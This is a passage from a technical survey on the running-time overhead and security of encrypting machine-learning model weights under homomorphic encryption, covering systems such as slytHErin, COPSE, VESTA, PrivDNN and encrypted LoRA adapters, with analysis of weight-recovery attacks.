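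The parties need only one round of messages. In ordinary bootstrapping, a single host has to evaluate the decryption formula on encrypted data, which is slow and uses many levels.

The batch was also half the size of those in the other two runs, at about 293 images (613.52 seconds in total, divided by 2.09 seconds per image). The run was therefore 2.2 times faster per image than the one with only the model encrypted, although the total times differ by a factor of 4.4.

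The ciphertexts probably had half as many slots. If slytHErin splits the 784 pixels of an image into 14 blocks of 56, 585 copies of a block fill 32,760 of the 32,768 slots at ring degree 2¹⁶, and 292 copies fill 16,352 of the 16,384 slots at half that ring degree. Joint refreshing uses no levels, so the parties can work with a smaller modulus, which is secure at a smaller ring degree, and every operation is faster on a smaller ciphertext.

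Avoiding bootstrapping also saves time when the weights are readable. In Safhire, a system built by Biswas and colleagues, the server applies the readable weights of one layer to encrypted data and returns the result to the client. The client decrypts it, applies the activation function and encrypts it again for the next layer. The server shuffles the results to make it harder for the client to reconstruct the weights. Safhire was 1.5 to 10.5 times faster than Orion, including the time to send data.

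A fair test of encrypted weights would compare this run with one in which the same three parties refresh ciphertexts together but the weights are readable. Intoci and colleagues did not run that test. In the other comparison, encrypted weights added 203 seconds for 585 images, so a rough guess is that they might add about 100 seconds for half as many. The run with readable weights would then take about 510 seconds, and encrypting the weights would slow it by about 20 percent. Encrypting the weights has a larger relative effect when refreshing is faster, because weight products then take up a larger share of the total time.

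Joint refreshing also requires every party to stay online during the run. Intoci and colleagues tested a 20-layer network on a local cluster with an average delay of 20 milliseconds. A run took 246 seconds with three parties and 354 seconds with twenty. A single owner whose model runs on a client's machine could refresh ciphertexts in a similar way, after the client masks them, but would have to be available throughout the calculation.

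### Wider layers and smaller batches

The test network is deep but narrow. Its one million weights are spread over 50 layers, an average of 20,000 per layer, which is roughly a 141 × 141 matrix. A single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in a language model has more than 16 times as many weights as the entire network.

Width matters because the number of weights in a fully connected layer grows with the square of the width, while the number of activations grows in proportion to it. If the layers were ten times wider, the host would do about 100 times as much multiplying by weights, but would process and refresh only about ten times as many activations. If f starts at 1.6 percent and all the other work grows tenfold, f rises to about 14 percent. With s = 6, encrypting the weights would then make the network take 1.7 times as long to run, instead of 1.08 times.

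The times per image also depend on having a full batch. On a five-layer network with readable weights, slytHErin took 3.7 seconds for one image and 4.08 seconds for 83. The 50-layer network with encrypted weights took 45 minutes for its batch of 585 images. Of the uses Intoci and colleagues suggest for an encrypted model, a trial before purchase might allow for that wait, since the customer probably has a few hundred images to test anyway. A smartwatch wearer has only one reading to process and wants an answer soon, and the watch has far less computing power than the 12-core machine in the test.

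## COPSE: decision forests with plaintext and encrypted models

slytHErin's 8 percent comes from comparing a run on encrypted data with a run on readable data. It doesn't show how much slower a host becomes when it already computes on encrypted data and the owner then encrypts the model too. Malik, Singhal and colleagues (2021), in *Vectorized Secure Evaluation of Decision Forests*, made that comparison for a different kind of model. Their system, COPSE, took roughly 1.4 times as long when the model was encrypted.

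A decision tree classifies an input by comparing its features with fixed thresholds. Each comparison, called a branch, determines the next one, until the input reaches a leaf with a label such as "approve" or "reject". A decision forest is a group of such trees, whose answers the user combines, usually by majority vote. The forest's thresholds and branches take the place of a neural network's weights.

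### What encryption hides and what leaks

The owner wants to hide the thresholds, the feature each branch tests and the shape of the trees. COPSE treats the list of features and the possible labels as public.

An ordinary program follows one path through each tree, but a host working on encrypted data can't read the outcome of any comparison, so it has to evaluate every branch for every input. Earlier encrypted systems evaluated the branches of a tree one after another. COPSE packs them into slots and evaluates them together, which made it about six times faster than the best earlier method on a single thread.

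COPSE stores the shape of the trees as encrypted matrices, with one ciphertext per diagonal. The host can count these ciphertexts to learn the number of branches (b) and the number of levels (d). The owner also has to announce how often the most frequently tested feature appears (K), so that the client can prepare its input. From the size of another matrix, the host can work out q, which is K times the number of features.

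| Arrangement | What the host learns | What a separate data owner learns |
|---|---|---|
| The owner rents a server for its own model and data | b, d, q | – |
| The owner hosts its own readable model | – | b, K |
| The client hosts the encrypted model | b, d, q, K | – |
| Owner, client and host are three parties | b, d, q, K | b, K |

In the last arrangement, the owner and the client use the same key, so neither is protected if the other colludes with the host. Malik and colleagues therefore tested only arrangements with two parties. HElib, the encryption library they used, did not yet support keys shared between parties.

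The answer leaks more than these sizes. COPSE returns a list with one slot per leaf and a 1 in the slot for the leaf that each tree reached, so the client learns how every tree voted. The client also needs a list of each slot's label. The owner could shuffle the slots and add dummy labels, but COPSE does neither.

Seeing the exact leaf also makes the thresholds easier to find. Once a client knows two values of a feature that lead to different leaves, it can try the value halfway between them and keep halving the gap. This finds an 8-bit threshold in about eight queries, even though the host never sees it.

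### One small tree in four stages

COPSE uses BGV, a scheme that has slots, rotations and relinearization like CKKS but computes exactly. In COPSE each slot holds one bit, so addition is exclusive or (1 + 1 = 0) and multiplication is logical "and".

An example tree takes two features, x and y. The first branch, d₀, tests whether y > 5. If not, d₁ tests whether x > 3 and leads to leaf A (no) or B (yes). If y > 5, d₂ tests whether y > 8 and leads to leaf C (no) or D (yes). The input x = 4, y = 7 should reach C.

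*Comparison.* The tree tests y twice, so K = 2, and the client repeats each feature twice, giving (4, 4, 7, 7). The owner groups its thresholds by feature and pads the other feature's group with a zero, giving (3, 0, 5, 8). The host compares the two lists slot by slot and gets (1, 1, 1, 0), the results for d₁, the padding, d₀ and d₂.

The host has to build each comparison from single bits. For two-bit numbers x₁x₂ and t₁t₂, with the higher bit first, x > t is

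x₁(1 + t₁) + (1 + x₁ + t₁)·x₂(1 + t₂).

If the owner encrypts the thresholds, x₁(1 + t₁) and x₂(1 + t₂) become ciphertext–ciphertext products. The product that joins the two parts multiplies two ciphertexts either way, because x is encrypted.

In the reshaping step, the host puts the results in tree order and removes the filler by multiplying them by a matrix of zeros and ones. For this tree, the matrix rows are (0, 0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), and the result is (d₀, d₁, d₂) = (1, 1, 0). The matrix is part of the model, so when the model is encrypted, every product in this step becomes a ciphertext–ciphertext product.

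*Level processing.* For each level, another matrix copies the result of the relevant branch to every leaf below it. The lower level gives (d₁, d₁, d₂, d₂) = (1, 1, 0, 0) for the leaves A, B, C and D. The host adds a mask with a 1 for each leaf on the "no" side of its branch, here (1, 0, 1, 0). The sum, (0, 1, 1, 0), marks B and C as the leaves possible at this level. The upper level gives (1, 1, 1, 1) + (1, 1, 0, 0) = (0, 0, 1, 1). Here too, encrypting the model turns all the matrix products into ciphertext–ciphertext products, but adding an encrypted mask takes little extra time.

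*Aggregation.* The host multiplies the levels together:

(0, 1, 1, 0) ⊙ (0, 0, 1, 1) = (0, 0, 1, 0).

Only C remains. Both factors depend on the client's data, so they are encrypted whether or not the model is.

With 8-bit thresholds, this encrypted tree takes up 20 ciphertexts: eight for the bits of the thresholds, four for the reshaping matrix, six for the level matrices and two for the masks.

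### The same forests with readable and encrypted models

Malik and colleagues generated eight random forests with two or three trees each, 10 to 20 branches, four to six levels, and 8-bit or 16-bit thresholds. They also trained forests of 5 and 15 trees on two public data sets, one about incomes and one about soccer matches. They ran the tests at 128-bit security on a server with 32 cores at 2.7 GHz and 192 GB of memory, and reported median times over 27 queries.

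The COPSE experiments compared a model that the host owned and left unencrypted with one owned by the same party as the data, which encrypted both. The data was encrypted in both cases and the host followed the same four stages, so the 1.4-fold difference reflects the encryption of the model much more directly than slytHErin's figure does.

### Why the ratio is about 1.4

The operation counts from Malik and colleagues help explain the ratio. The table applies them to a test forest with 15 branches, five levels and 8-bit thresholds. It assumes that eight branches test one feature and seven test the other, and that each threshold bit is used in one multiplication, as in the formula above.

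| Stage | Multiplications | Multiplications by part of the model | Rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 46 | 8 | 0 |
| Reshaping | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Level processing | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Aggregation | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 145 | 99 | 91 |

Encrypting the model slows down 99 of the 145 multiplications. The other 46 have two encrypted factors even when the model is in plaintext. Because the matrices are packed by diagonals, the host needs 91 rotations whether or not the model is encrypted.

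Rho and colleagues found that a plaintext–ciphertext product in CKKS takes a sixth as long as a ciphertext–ciphertext product. If the same ratio holds here, and a rotation takes as long as a ciphertext–ciphertext product, the encrypted forest takes 145 + 91 = 236 units of time and the plaintext one takes 46 + 99/6 + 91, or about 154, a ratio of 1.54. The same calculation gives ratios between 1.4 and 1.6 for all eight random forests. These are slightly above the measured figure, but the one-sixth comes from a different scheme on a GPU.

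The comparison stage lowers the ratio because most of its products have two encrypted factors even when the model is plaintext. With 16-bit thresholds, it needs 110 multiplications instead of 46, and the estimated ratio falls from 1.54 to 1.42. But the comparison stage takes the same time regardless of the number of branches, while the time for level processing grows with both branches and levels. In a very large forest, nearly all the work would be matrix products, each with one rotation and one multiplication, and the estimated ratio would approach 1.7.

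Encrypting the model slows forests more than it slowed slytHErin's network, partly because forests need less work besides multiplying by the model. This forest needs only about eleven sequential multiplications, and the counts include no bootstrapping. In the estimate, multiplying by the model takes 11 percent of the time with a plaintext forest, compared with perhaps 1.6 percent in slytHErin.

Most of the slowdown comes from hiding the trees' shape. Encrypting only the thresholds would slow just eight multiplications and add about 4 percent to the estimated time. The host would then know which feature each branch tests and where the branch leads, but not the value it compares the feature against.

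The host could also reduce the slowdown by postponing relinearization, so that the matrices would need six relinearizations instead of 91. If a product without relinearization takes twice as long as a plaintext–ciphertext product, the estimated ratio falls to about 1.2.

### Faster methods for readable forests

The measured ratio may understate the slowdown from encrypting a forest, because COPSE runs the same procedure on readable models and doesn't take the shortcuts they allow. In the small tree, for example, one of the four diagonals of the reshaping matrix contains only zeros, so a host that can read the model could skip that diagonal and its rotation. If the matrix is encrypted, the host can't tell that the diagonal is all zeros.

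The comparisons offer a larger saving. In *Faster Private Decision Tree Evaluation for Batched Input from Homomorphic Encryption*, Cong, Kang and colleagues write each number as a string of bits with a fixed number of ones. Suppose the strings have four bits and two ones, and the threshold is 0110. The host can check whether an encrypted feature equals the threshold with a single multiplication, of the feature's second and third bits. The product is 1 only if both bits are 1, and 0110 is the only string with two ones for which that is true. If the threshold were encrypted, the host wouldn't know which bits to pick. It would have to multiply each of the feature's four bits by the corresponding threshold bit, add the products, and use a fifth multiplication to check that the sum is two. A "greater than" test combines several such equality checks.

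With these shortcuts, Cong and colleagues compared 16-bit numbers up to 72 times faster than Level Up, an earlier system, and evaluated whole trees up to 17 times faster in batches of 16,384 inputs. These figures don't measure the effect of encrypting the model, since Level Up also has readable thresholds and packs its data differently. But Level Up's equality check would also work on encrypted thresholds, while the faster check used by Cong and colleagues would not. An encrypted forest could therefore take well over 1.4 times as long as a readable one evaluated with the best available method.

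### VESTA: three parties and an encrypted model

In *VESTA*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a faster version of COPSE for three separate parties: a model owner, a data owner and a server that does the computation. The model's thresholds, matrices and masks are all encrypted, and so is the data owner's data.

VESTA removes the reshaping stage. COPSE multiplies the comparison results by the reshaping matrix, then by each level matrix. The owner knows all these matrices, so in VESTA the owner multiplies each level matrix by the reshaping matrix before encryption. In the small tree, the combined matrix for the lower level has the rows (1, 0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Multiplying it by the comparison results (1, 1, 1, 0) gives (1, 1, 0, 0) directly. The host stores and multiplies by one fewer encrypted matrix, and the answer is the same.

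The owner can also divide a large forest into groups of trees. The matrices consist mostly of zeros, which the host can't skip, and their size grows roughly with the square of the number of branches. Two half-sized forests therefore need about half as many matrix entries in total. When Zhao and colleagues gave each group its own processor core, dividing a forest into m groups made evaluation about m times faster and reduced memory use to about 1/m. When the groups ran one after another, evaluation was slower than with the undivided forest, because the host had to repeat the comparison stage for each group. The client also learns how many groups there are and how many branches and leaves each one has.

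Zhao and colleagues ran COPSE's test forests on a 32-core server with 1 TB of memory. VESTA was up to 2.1 times faster than COPSE on average and used 59.4 percent less memory. Both systems used encrypted models in these tests, so the speedup doesn't show that encrypting a forest no longer adds overhead. A host with unencrypted matrices could also multiply them in advance and divide the forest in the same way.

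VESTA uses the same encryption library and settings as COPSE, and Zhao and colleagues describe its security as equivalent to COPSE's. They assume an honest-but-curious server. If the owner and the client share one key, VESTA has the same weakness to collusion as COPSE's three-party arrangement.

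## Encrypting only some of the weights: partially oblivious inference and PrivDNN

In COPSE, encrypting a whole decision forest is estimated to add about 54 percent to its running time, and encrypting only the thresholds about 4 percent. The owner of a neural network can likewise encrypt only some of its weights. *Partially Oblivious Neural Network Inference* (Rizomiliotis, Diou and colleagues, 2022) encrypts a chosen share of the weights in a network that runs on encrypted data. PrivDNN, by Ren and colleagues, encrypts a few filters of a network that runs on readable data, so the rest of the work is ordinary arithmetic.

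Both systems run much faster than a fully encrypted network, but their security doesn't depend on encryption alone. Although the encrypted weights stay secret, an attacker may find other weights that work almost as well, and only experiments can show how hard that is.

### Running time as the encrypted share grows

Rizomiliotis and colleagues assume a server that neither the model owner nor the data owner trusts. The two owners encrypt the weights and the data under the same key. The server multiplies by the weights in CKKS and uses garbled circuits, an interactive protocol for computing on secret values, for the nonlinear functions. The protocol returns fresh ciphertexts after every layer, so the server never has to bootstrap.

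They timed only the multiplications by weights, because rotations and additions take the same time whether or not the weights are encrypted. The table gives each time as a multiple of the time with unencrypted weights.

| Share of weights encrypted | 128 × 10 layer, with rescaling | 128 × 10 layer, without rescaling | 3 × 3 convolution, without rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
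| 20% | 1.55 | 4.8 | 8 |
| 50% | 2.15 | 10.4 | 18.15 |
| 80% | 2.7 | 15.9 | 29.7 |
| 100% | 3.11 | 19.8 | 36.11 |

The times rise linearly with the number of encrypted weights, because each one adds about the same amount of work. But the owner can't choose every weight separately, because weights packed into the same ciphertext must all be encrypted or all left readable. In the 128 × 10 layer, the 128 weights leading to one output form such a group.

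Full encryption makes the small layer 3.11 times slower and the convolution 36.11 times slower. The ratios differ mainly because only the first includes rescaling. Plaintext–ciphertext and ciphertext–ciphertext products need the same rescaling step, which takes much longer than a plaintext–ciphertext product, so including it lowers the ratio. Rizomiliotis and colleagues also timed the operations separately. In the table below, one unit is the time for a plaintext–ciphertext product at the smallest ring degree, and the last two rows are calculated from the others.

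| Operation | N = 2¹² | N = 2¹³ | N = 2¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintext–ciphertext product | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Ciphertext–ciphertext product | 2.7 | 12.3 | 60 |
| Relinearization | 16.1 | 80 | 477 |
| Rescaling | 7.6 | 38.5 | 175.7 |
| Slowdown without rescaling | 18.8 | 23.1 | 33.6 |
| Slowdown with rescaling | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.7 |

Without rescaling, the small layer is 19.8 times slower. The remaining gap between 19.8 and 36.11 probably comes from the encryption settings. Relinearization takes 16 times as long as a plaintext–ciphertext product at the smallest ring degree and 30 times as long at the largest, and the two measured slowdowns are close to those calculated for these settings. The paper also lists times with rescaling for a 2,048 × 128 layer, but they rise and fall as the encrypted share grows. Four of them repeat entries from the table without rescaling, so they look like a copying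 error.

A server can skip rescaling if garbled circuits refresh the ciphertexts after each layer. A network that stays in CKKS has to rescale, so the lower figure is the better guide for it. The 36-fold slowdown also assumes that the server relinearizes after every product. The nine products of a 3 × 3 filter are added slot by slot, so the server could add them first and relinearize only the sum. This would reduce the slowdown from 33.6 to about 7, based on the times in the last column.

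### The claim that 80 percent of the weights can be revealed

Rizomiliotis and colleagues conclude that the owner of a network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, can reveal 80 percent of the weights with practically no loss of security, and that doing so makes the multiplications four times faster. This fourfold speedup matches the times without rescaling (19.8 against 4.8 for the small layer). With rescaling, the multiplications would be only twice as fast.

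To measure security, they define the attacker's advantage as the accuracy of the model it can build from the revealed weights, minus the accuracy of the model it can build without any. The attacker knows the architecture and has a few images for testing its results, but not enough data to train. It therefore replaces each encrypted weight with a guess: zero, the average of the revealed weights in the same layer, a random number from a standard normal distribution, or one from a normal distribution fitted to the revealed weights.

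The experiments used two convolutional networks, one with three layers of weights for MNIST and one with eight for CIFAR-10. The owner encrypted either random weights or those with the largest average size. The owner also always encrypted the biases, which are the constants that each layer adds to its outputs. The table shows the attacker's accuracy, in percent, with the best of the four guesses.

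| Share of weights encrypted | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, largest | MNIST, random | MNIST, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only biases | 57.9 | 38.0 | 98.9 | 98.6 |
| 20% | 28.2 | 18.9 | 95.4 | 87.7 |
| 30% | 11.2 | 11.8 | 93.6 | 77.2 |
| 50% | 10.2 | 10.3 | 81.8 | 43.2 |
| 80% | 10.0 | 10.3 | 19.4 | 20.1 |

The complete CIFAR-10 networks reached about 80 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent for random guessing. With 20 percent of the weights encrypted, the attacker still did noticeably better than guessing. Encrypting 30 percent removed nearly all of that advantage. The MNIST network needed a far larger share of its weights encrypted, so a share that protects one network won't necessarily protect another.

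Encrypting the largest weights seems to protect the CIFAR-10 network better than encrypting random ones, but the two sets of results come from separately trained networks. When only the biases were encrypted, the choice of weights could not have mattered, yet the attacker's accuracy still differed by 20 points between the two networks.

The first row also points to a weakness in the measure. Hiding only the biases cut the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by more than 20 points, even though the network has only a few hundred biases and about 550,000 weights. An attacker with some training data could probably relearn a few hundred constants quickly. The test therefore measures how much accuracy the network loses when parts are missing, but gives little evidence of how hard it would be to restore that accuracy.

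### How PrivDNN chooses its core neurons

PrivDNN also looks for weights that the network can't do without. Its unit of encryption is a whole convolutional filter, which Ren and colleagues call a neuron, and they take the encrypted filters from the first two convolutional layers. They compare three accuracies, in percent: A₀ for the original network, Aₛ for a client that gets the owner's help with the encrypted filters, and Aᵣ for a client that has to leave those filters out. A good choice keeps Aₛ close to A₀ and makes Aᵣ much lower. The score for a set of filters is

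score = −σ(A₀ − Aₛ) + σ((Aₛ − Aᵣ)/5),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Dividing by 5 makes one point of accuracy lost by paying clients count for more than one point taken from an attacker.

The owner sets the number of filters to encrypt in each layer. LeNet-5, a small network for MNIST, has 6 filters in the first layer and 16 in the second, so there are 120,120 ways to choose two from the first and six from the second. Ren and colleagues tested them all. The best set gave authorized clients 99.26 percent accuracy and everyone else 77.32 percent. For VGG16, a larger network, choosing 20 of the 64 filters in each of the first two layers allows about 4 × 10³² combinations. PrivDNN therefore adds one filter at a time, choosing the one that gives the best score at each step. On two versions of LeNet-5, this greedy search found the best set in 13 of 18 cases, within three minutes each time. On AlexNet,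 it took up to 34 hours, but the owner has to run it only once.

They also tried pruning methods, which normally find filters that can be removed without harming the network, and encrypted the filters those methods would keep. The two fastest methods took two or three seconds on LeNet-5, but the unencrypted part of the network usually stayed too accurate.

### Decryption between layers

The client receives the readable filters, the encrypted filters and all the later layers in readable form. It runs a batch of images through the first two convolutional layers, using ordinary arithmetic for the readable filters and CKKS for the encrypted ones. In the second layer, encrypted filters use the outputs of all the first-layer filters, but readable filters use only the readable outputs, which slightly changes the network. The client masks the outputs of the encrypted second-layer filters with a random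 factor for each filter, the owner decrypts the masked outputs, and the client finishes the calculation on readable values.

The client itself reads the label, so the owner never sees the prediction. Because the owner decrypts after two layers, the encrypted calculation stays short and needs no bootstrapping. The later layers can also use standard activation functions instead of polynomials.

The random factor hides the client's data less well than slytHErin's mask, which adds a random-looking number to every value. If a filter's outputs are 2, 4 and 0 and the factor is 3, the owner sees 6, 12 and 0, which is the same picture at a different brightness. Ren and colleagues tried to reconstruct images from masked outputs with two published attacks and got nothing recognizable, even when every second-layer filter was encrypted. An attack designed to ignore brightness might do better.

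### Time and memory

Ren and colleagues tested five networks on a desktop computer with an eight-core processor and 64 GB of memory.

| Images | Network | Original accuracy | Accuracy for authorized clients, 25% of filters encrypted | Accuracy without the encrypted filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | LeNet-5 | 99.36% | – | – |
| EMNIST letters | LeNet-5, widened | 93.08% | – | – |
| GTSRB traffic signs | AlexNet | 93.51% | 94.17% | 79.90% |
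| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 90.22% | 91.18% | 60.34% |
| Tiny-ImageNet photographs | ResNet18 | 72.00% | 72.16% | 43.18% |

The 25 percent refers to the first two convolutional layers. In the Tiny-ImageNet figures, an answer counts as correct if the right label is among the top five. For the two LeNet-5 networks, the owner sets a number of filters instead of a percentage.

With one filter encrypted in the first layer of LeNet-5 and four in the second, PrivDNN took 190 seconds to process a batch of 5,000 MNIST images. With the whole network encrypted, the same batch took 5,647 seconds, 29.7 times as long.

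The smaller number of encrypted operations explains only part of the speedup. Each image requires 281,640 multiplications, of which 52,800 (18.75 percent) involve encrypted filters. That reduction alone would make the network about five times faster. Ren and colleagues explain that full encryption also needs settings that allow more successive multiplications, and these settings slow every operation. The fully encrypted network may also have been slow because its weights did not fit into the computer's memory.

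Those weights took up 151 GB in the first fully connected layer alone. PrivDNN needed about 2.5 GB with one and three encrypted filters, and 5 GB with two and six. But the fully encrypted network used an unusually wasteful layout. The 151 GB layer has 30,720 weights, so each takes up about 5 MB, the size of a whole ciphertext. Jiang and colleagues encrypted a complete MNIST network of 17,220 weights in 166 MB, although with weaker security settings. PrivDNN would save much less memory compared with a more compact layout.

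PrivDNN could also be faster. It encrypts the outputs of readable first-layer filters before passing them to encrypted second-layer filters, so both factors in each multiplication are encrypted. This isn't necessary, because a host can multiply an encrypted weight by a readable number. If the client left those outputs readable, only 6,400 of the 52,800 multiplications would have two encrypted factors.

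### Retraining the missing filters

Unlike the attacker in the first system, a client may have training data, so Ren and colleagues tested what they call a model recovery attack. The attacker replaces the encrypted filters with new ones and retrains the whole network on up to 1,000 labeled images. The table shows the retrained network's accuracy, in percent, when the attacker uses 1,000 images.

| Filters encrypted in the first two layers | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Tiny-ImageNet |
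|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, before retraining | 55.9 | 69.0 | 45.7 |
| 50%, after retraining | 83.6 | 92.7 | 66.2 |
| 75%, before retraining | 24.9 | 38.0 | 26.8 |
| 75%, after retraining | 58.2 | 90.4 | 61.9 |
| 100%, before retraining | 9.8 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 100%, after retraining | 30.2 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| New network trained on the same images | 49.9 | 91.5 | 10.1 |

Ren and colleagues describe the protected networks as relatively resilient, because the last few points of accuracy are the hardest to gain and an attacker rarely recovers them. But with half of the filters encrypted, the attacker came within seven points of the original network's accuracy on all three datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, the attacker reached 61.9 percent even with three quarters of the filters encrypted. A new network trained on the same images reached only 10.1 percent, so most of the original network's value was evidently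 in the unencrypted layers.

Encrypting all the filters in the first two layers seems to stop the attack, and Ren and colleagues suggest doing this if better attacks appear. In large networks these layers hold less than 5 percent of the weights. But with these layers encrypted, the retrained networks did worse than new ones trained on the same images. An attacker can discard the readable weights and start again, so a competent one would do at least as well as the last row. The MNIST results also suggest that the attack was poorly tuned. After retraining on 1,000 images, the attacker reached 90.5 percent with three encrypted filters and 94.4 percent with six, although encrypting more filters should make the attack harder.

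The limit of 1,000 labeled images is another assumption. An authorized client can label any number of images by running the model on them, unless the owner restricts how many batches it decrypts.

### Weights that leak through the decrypted outputs

The client learns more than labels, because the owner sends back the exact outputs of the encrypted filters. If only second-layer filters were encrypted, each output would be a sum of 150 numbers the client knows, each multiplied by an unknown weight, plus a constant. One MNIST image gives 64 such sums per filter, so the client could solve for all the weights after a few images, without breaking the encryption or departing from the protocol.

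Encrypting first-layer filters as well makes the equations harder to solve, because the client doesn't see those filters' outputs. In the version of LeNet-5 with one encrypted filter in the first layer and four in the second, there are 625 unknown weights, not counting biases. But 500 of them still multiply numbers the client knows, and every image adds 256 equations. A client could probably find weights that reproduce the outputs. The retraining tests used only labeled images, so they don't measure this risk. Encrypting all the first-layer filters would remove the known inputs, but the client would still see the outputs of the two encrypted layers for any image it chooses.

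The client also knows the ciphertexts it sends and their decryptions, which Li and Micciancio's key-recovery attack requires. As in slytHErin, the owner would have to add noise or round the results.

A dishonest client could send encrypted weights instead of outputs. To counter this, Ren and colleagues add a convolutional layer with a single 5 × 5 filter. The owner keeps this filter secret and applies it to the decrypted values before returning them. It lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percent, and the owner can retrain it to get a different filter.

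This defense appears to have a gap. If the client sends a grid with one encrypted weight and zeros everywhere else, it gets back the secret filter multiplied by that weight. Repeating this for every weight reveals them all up to a common factor, and a grid with an encrypted 1 reveals the factor. Changing the filter between batches wouldn't help if the client sent all the grids in one batch. The owner would have to recognize and refuse such grids.

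Another partial defense failed because it reused a secret. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) examines language models whose weights are stored in scrambled order outside a trusted execution environment. To save time, the protected part reuses masking noise from a fixed set prepared in advance. An attacker can filter out this noise, recover the secret order layer by layer and unscramble the entire model.

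### Attackers with a public model

An attacker can also fill in the hidden weights from a published network. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) tested this against systems that hide part of a network in a trusted execution environment and run the rest on an ordinary GPU. The hiding method differs from homomorphic encryption, but in both cases the attacker can read some weights and not others.

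Their attacker downloads a pre-trained network with the same or an equivalent architecture, copies the victim's readable weights into it and trains it on labels obtained from queries. The number of queries is less than 1 percent of the size of the training set. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the resulting network reached 93.0 percent accuracy with nothing hidden, 91.3 percent with the first four layers hidden, 87.4 percent with the largest 1 percent of the weights hidden and 14.6 percent with everything hidden.

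Zhang and colleagues then hid more of the model until the attack worked no better than against a fully hidden one. On average across three networks and four image datasets, they had to hide 95 percent of the computation when they started from the first layer, and 91 percent when they started from the largest weights. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, they had to hide everything. PrivDNN and partially oblivious inference use these same two strategies, and partial encryption would save very little time if it had to cover that much of the computation.

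The victim networks in these tests had been fine-tuned from public networks, which made the missing parts easier to replace. Ren and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, so filters from a public network would not fit them as well. The results are still a serious warning for the many owners who start from public models.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the flaw in the earlier methods is choosing the secret part after training, when private data has already influenced every weight. Their alternative, TEESlice, leaves a public network unchanged and trains small additional pieces on the private data. Only these pieces and the nonlinear functions, about 5 percent of the computation on average, have to run in the protected environment. The attacker's accuracy was 1.23 times what it reached against a fully hidden model, compared with 3.76 to 4.28 times for the earlier methods. *TEESlice*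 (2024), a later paper on the same system, also treats the protection of a fully hidden model that returns only labels as the best a partial method can offer.

An owner could instead encrypt such added pieces homomorphically, and the readable weights would contain nothing private. But unless the owner decrypted between layers, the host would have to run the rest of the public network on encrypted activations, mostly with plaintext–ciphertext products.

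## Encrypted adapter weights in a language model

Like TEESlice, Rho and colleagues' transformer has private weights added to a public network, but its added weights are homomorphically encrypted. They found that inference took 46 percent longer with all the transformer's weights encrypted than with only the added ones encrypted.

### Weights encrypted under the user's key

A company runs a BERT-style language model on its server, and a user wants a version adapted to her private texts. Her computer converts each text into embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens, encrypts them with her key, and sends them to the server. The server then fine-tunes the model, which means adjusting its weights to reduce its errors on her texts. The adjustments depend on encrypted data, so they are encrypted too, and the server can't read them. When the user later sends an encrypted query,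 the server combines the original, unencrypted weights with the encrypted adjustments and returns an encrypted answer.

This protects the user from the company, but Rho and colleagues state that their approach does not address the theft of model weights. Their timings still apply when the owner of the weights holds the key, because multiplying two ciphertexts takes the same time whoever holds it.

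### Two thin matrices instead of a large one

Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight, so an n × n matrix W becomes W + ΔW, and the encrypted ΔW is as large as W. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps W fixed and restricts the change to a product AB. A has n rows and r columns, B has r rows and n columns, and the rank r is much smaller than n. This pair of matrices is called an adapter. For an input X, the server computes

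X(W + AB) = XW + (XA)B.

XW is a plaintext–ciphertext product. The other two products each multiply two encrypted matrices, but they are small. If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a full ΔW would have 16,777,216 encrypted weights. At rank 8, A and B have 32,768 weights each, or 65,536 in total, which is 256 times fewer. At ring degree 2¹⁶, A and B fill one ciphertext each, while ΔW would fill 512.

The server has to multiply X by A first, then multiply the result by B. Suppose X is (1, 2), A is the column (3, 1), and B is the row (2, 5). Then XA = 5 and (XA)B = (10, 25). Multiplying A by B first would give a full encrypted matrix with the rows (6, 15) and (2, 5). The answer would be the same, but the server would again have to multiply X by a full encrypted matrix.

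### Timings on one GPU

Rho and colleagues ran their tests on RTX 4090 graphics cards at 128-bit security. The table gives times on a single card. In the matrix products, the left matrix is always encrypted.

| Operation | Weights readable | Weights encrypted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying one ciphertext by packed weights | 0.1 ms | 0.6 ms | 6 |
| Rotating packed weights | 0.02 ms | 0.49 ms | 24 |
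| 128 × 256 matrix by 256 × 256 weights | 0.138 s | 0.297 s | 2.2 |
| 128 × 512 matrix by 512 × 512 weights | 0.139 s | 0.463 s | 3.3 |
| 128 × 768 matrix by 768 × 768 weights | 0.275 s | 1.259 s | 4.6 |

The rotations matter because the server uses the 2018 method of Jiang and colleagues. In private fine-tuning, the new weights exist only as ciphertexts on the server, so nobody can rearrange them before encryption, as a weight owner could.

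Rho and colleagues expect the ratio to keep rising with the size of the matrix, but their figures are weak evidence for that. The time with readable weights barely changes between sizes 256 and 512, although the larger matrix has four times as many weights, so fixed overhead probably makes the first two ratios too low. Bae and colleagues found ratios of five to seven for much larger matrices when they included format conversions.

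### Inference and fine-tuning with and without LoRA

The test model has two transformer layers, a width of 768 and inputs of 128 tokens. Rho and colleagues added rank-2 adapters to the three matrices in each layer that compute the queries, keys and values for attention. They also replaced softmax, which needs a maximum and a division, with a Gaussian kernel. The kernel's score for a query q and a key k is exp(−‖q − k‖²/c), where c is a constant, and computing it takes about a sixth as long as softmax.

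| Time for one input | All weights fine-tuned, softmax | LoRA, softmax | LoRA, Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 61.84 s | 42.44 s | 26.5 s |
| Fine-tuning step | 423.55 s | 76.97 s | 61.03 s |
| Optimizer's part of the step | 252.83 s | 10.31 s | 10.31 s |

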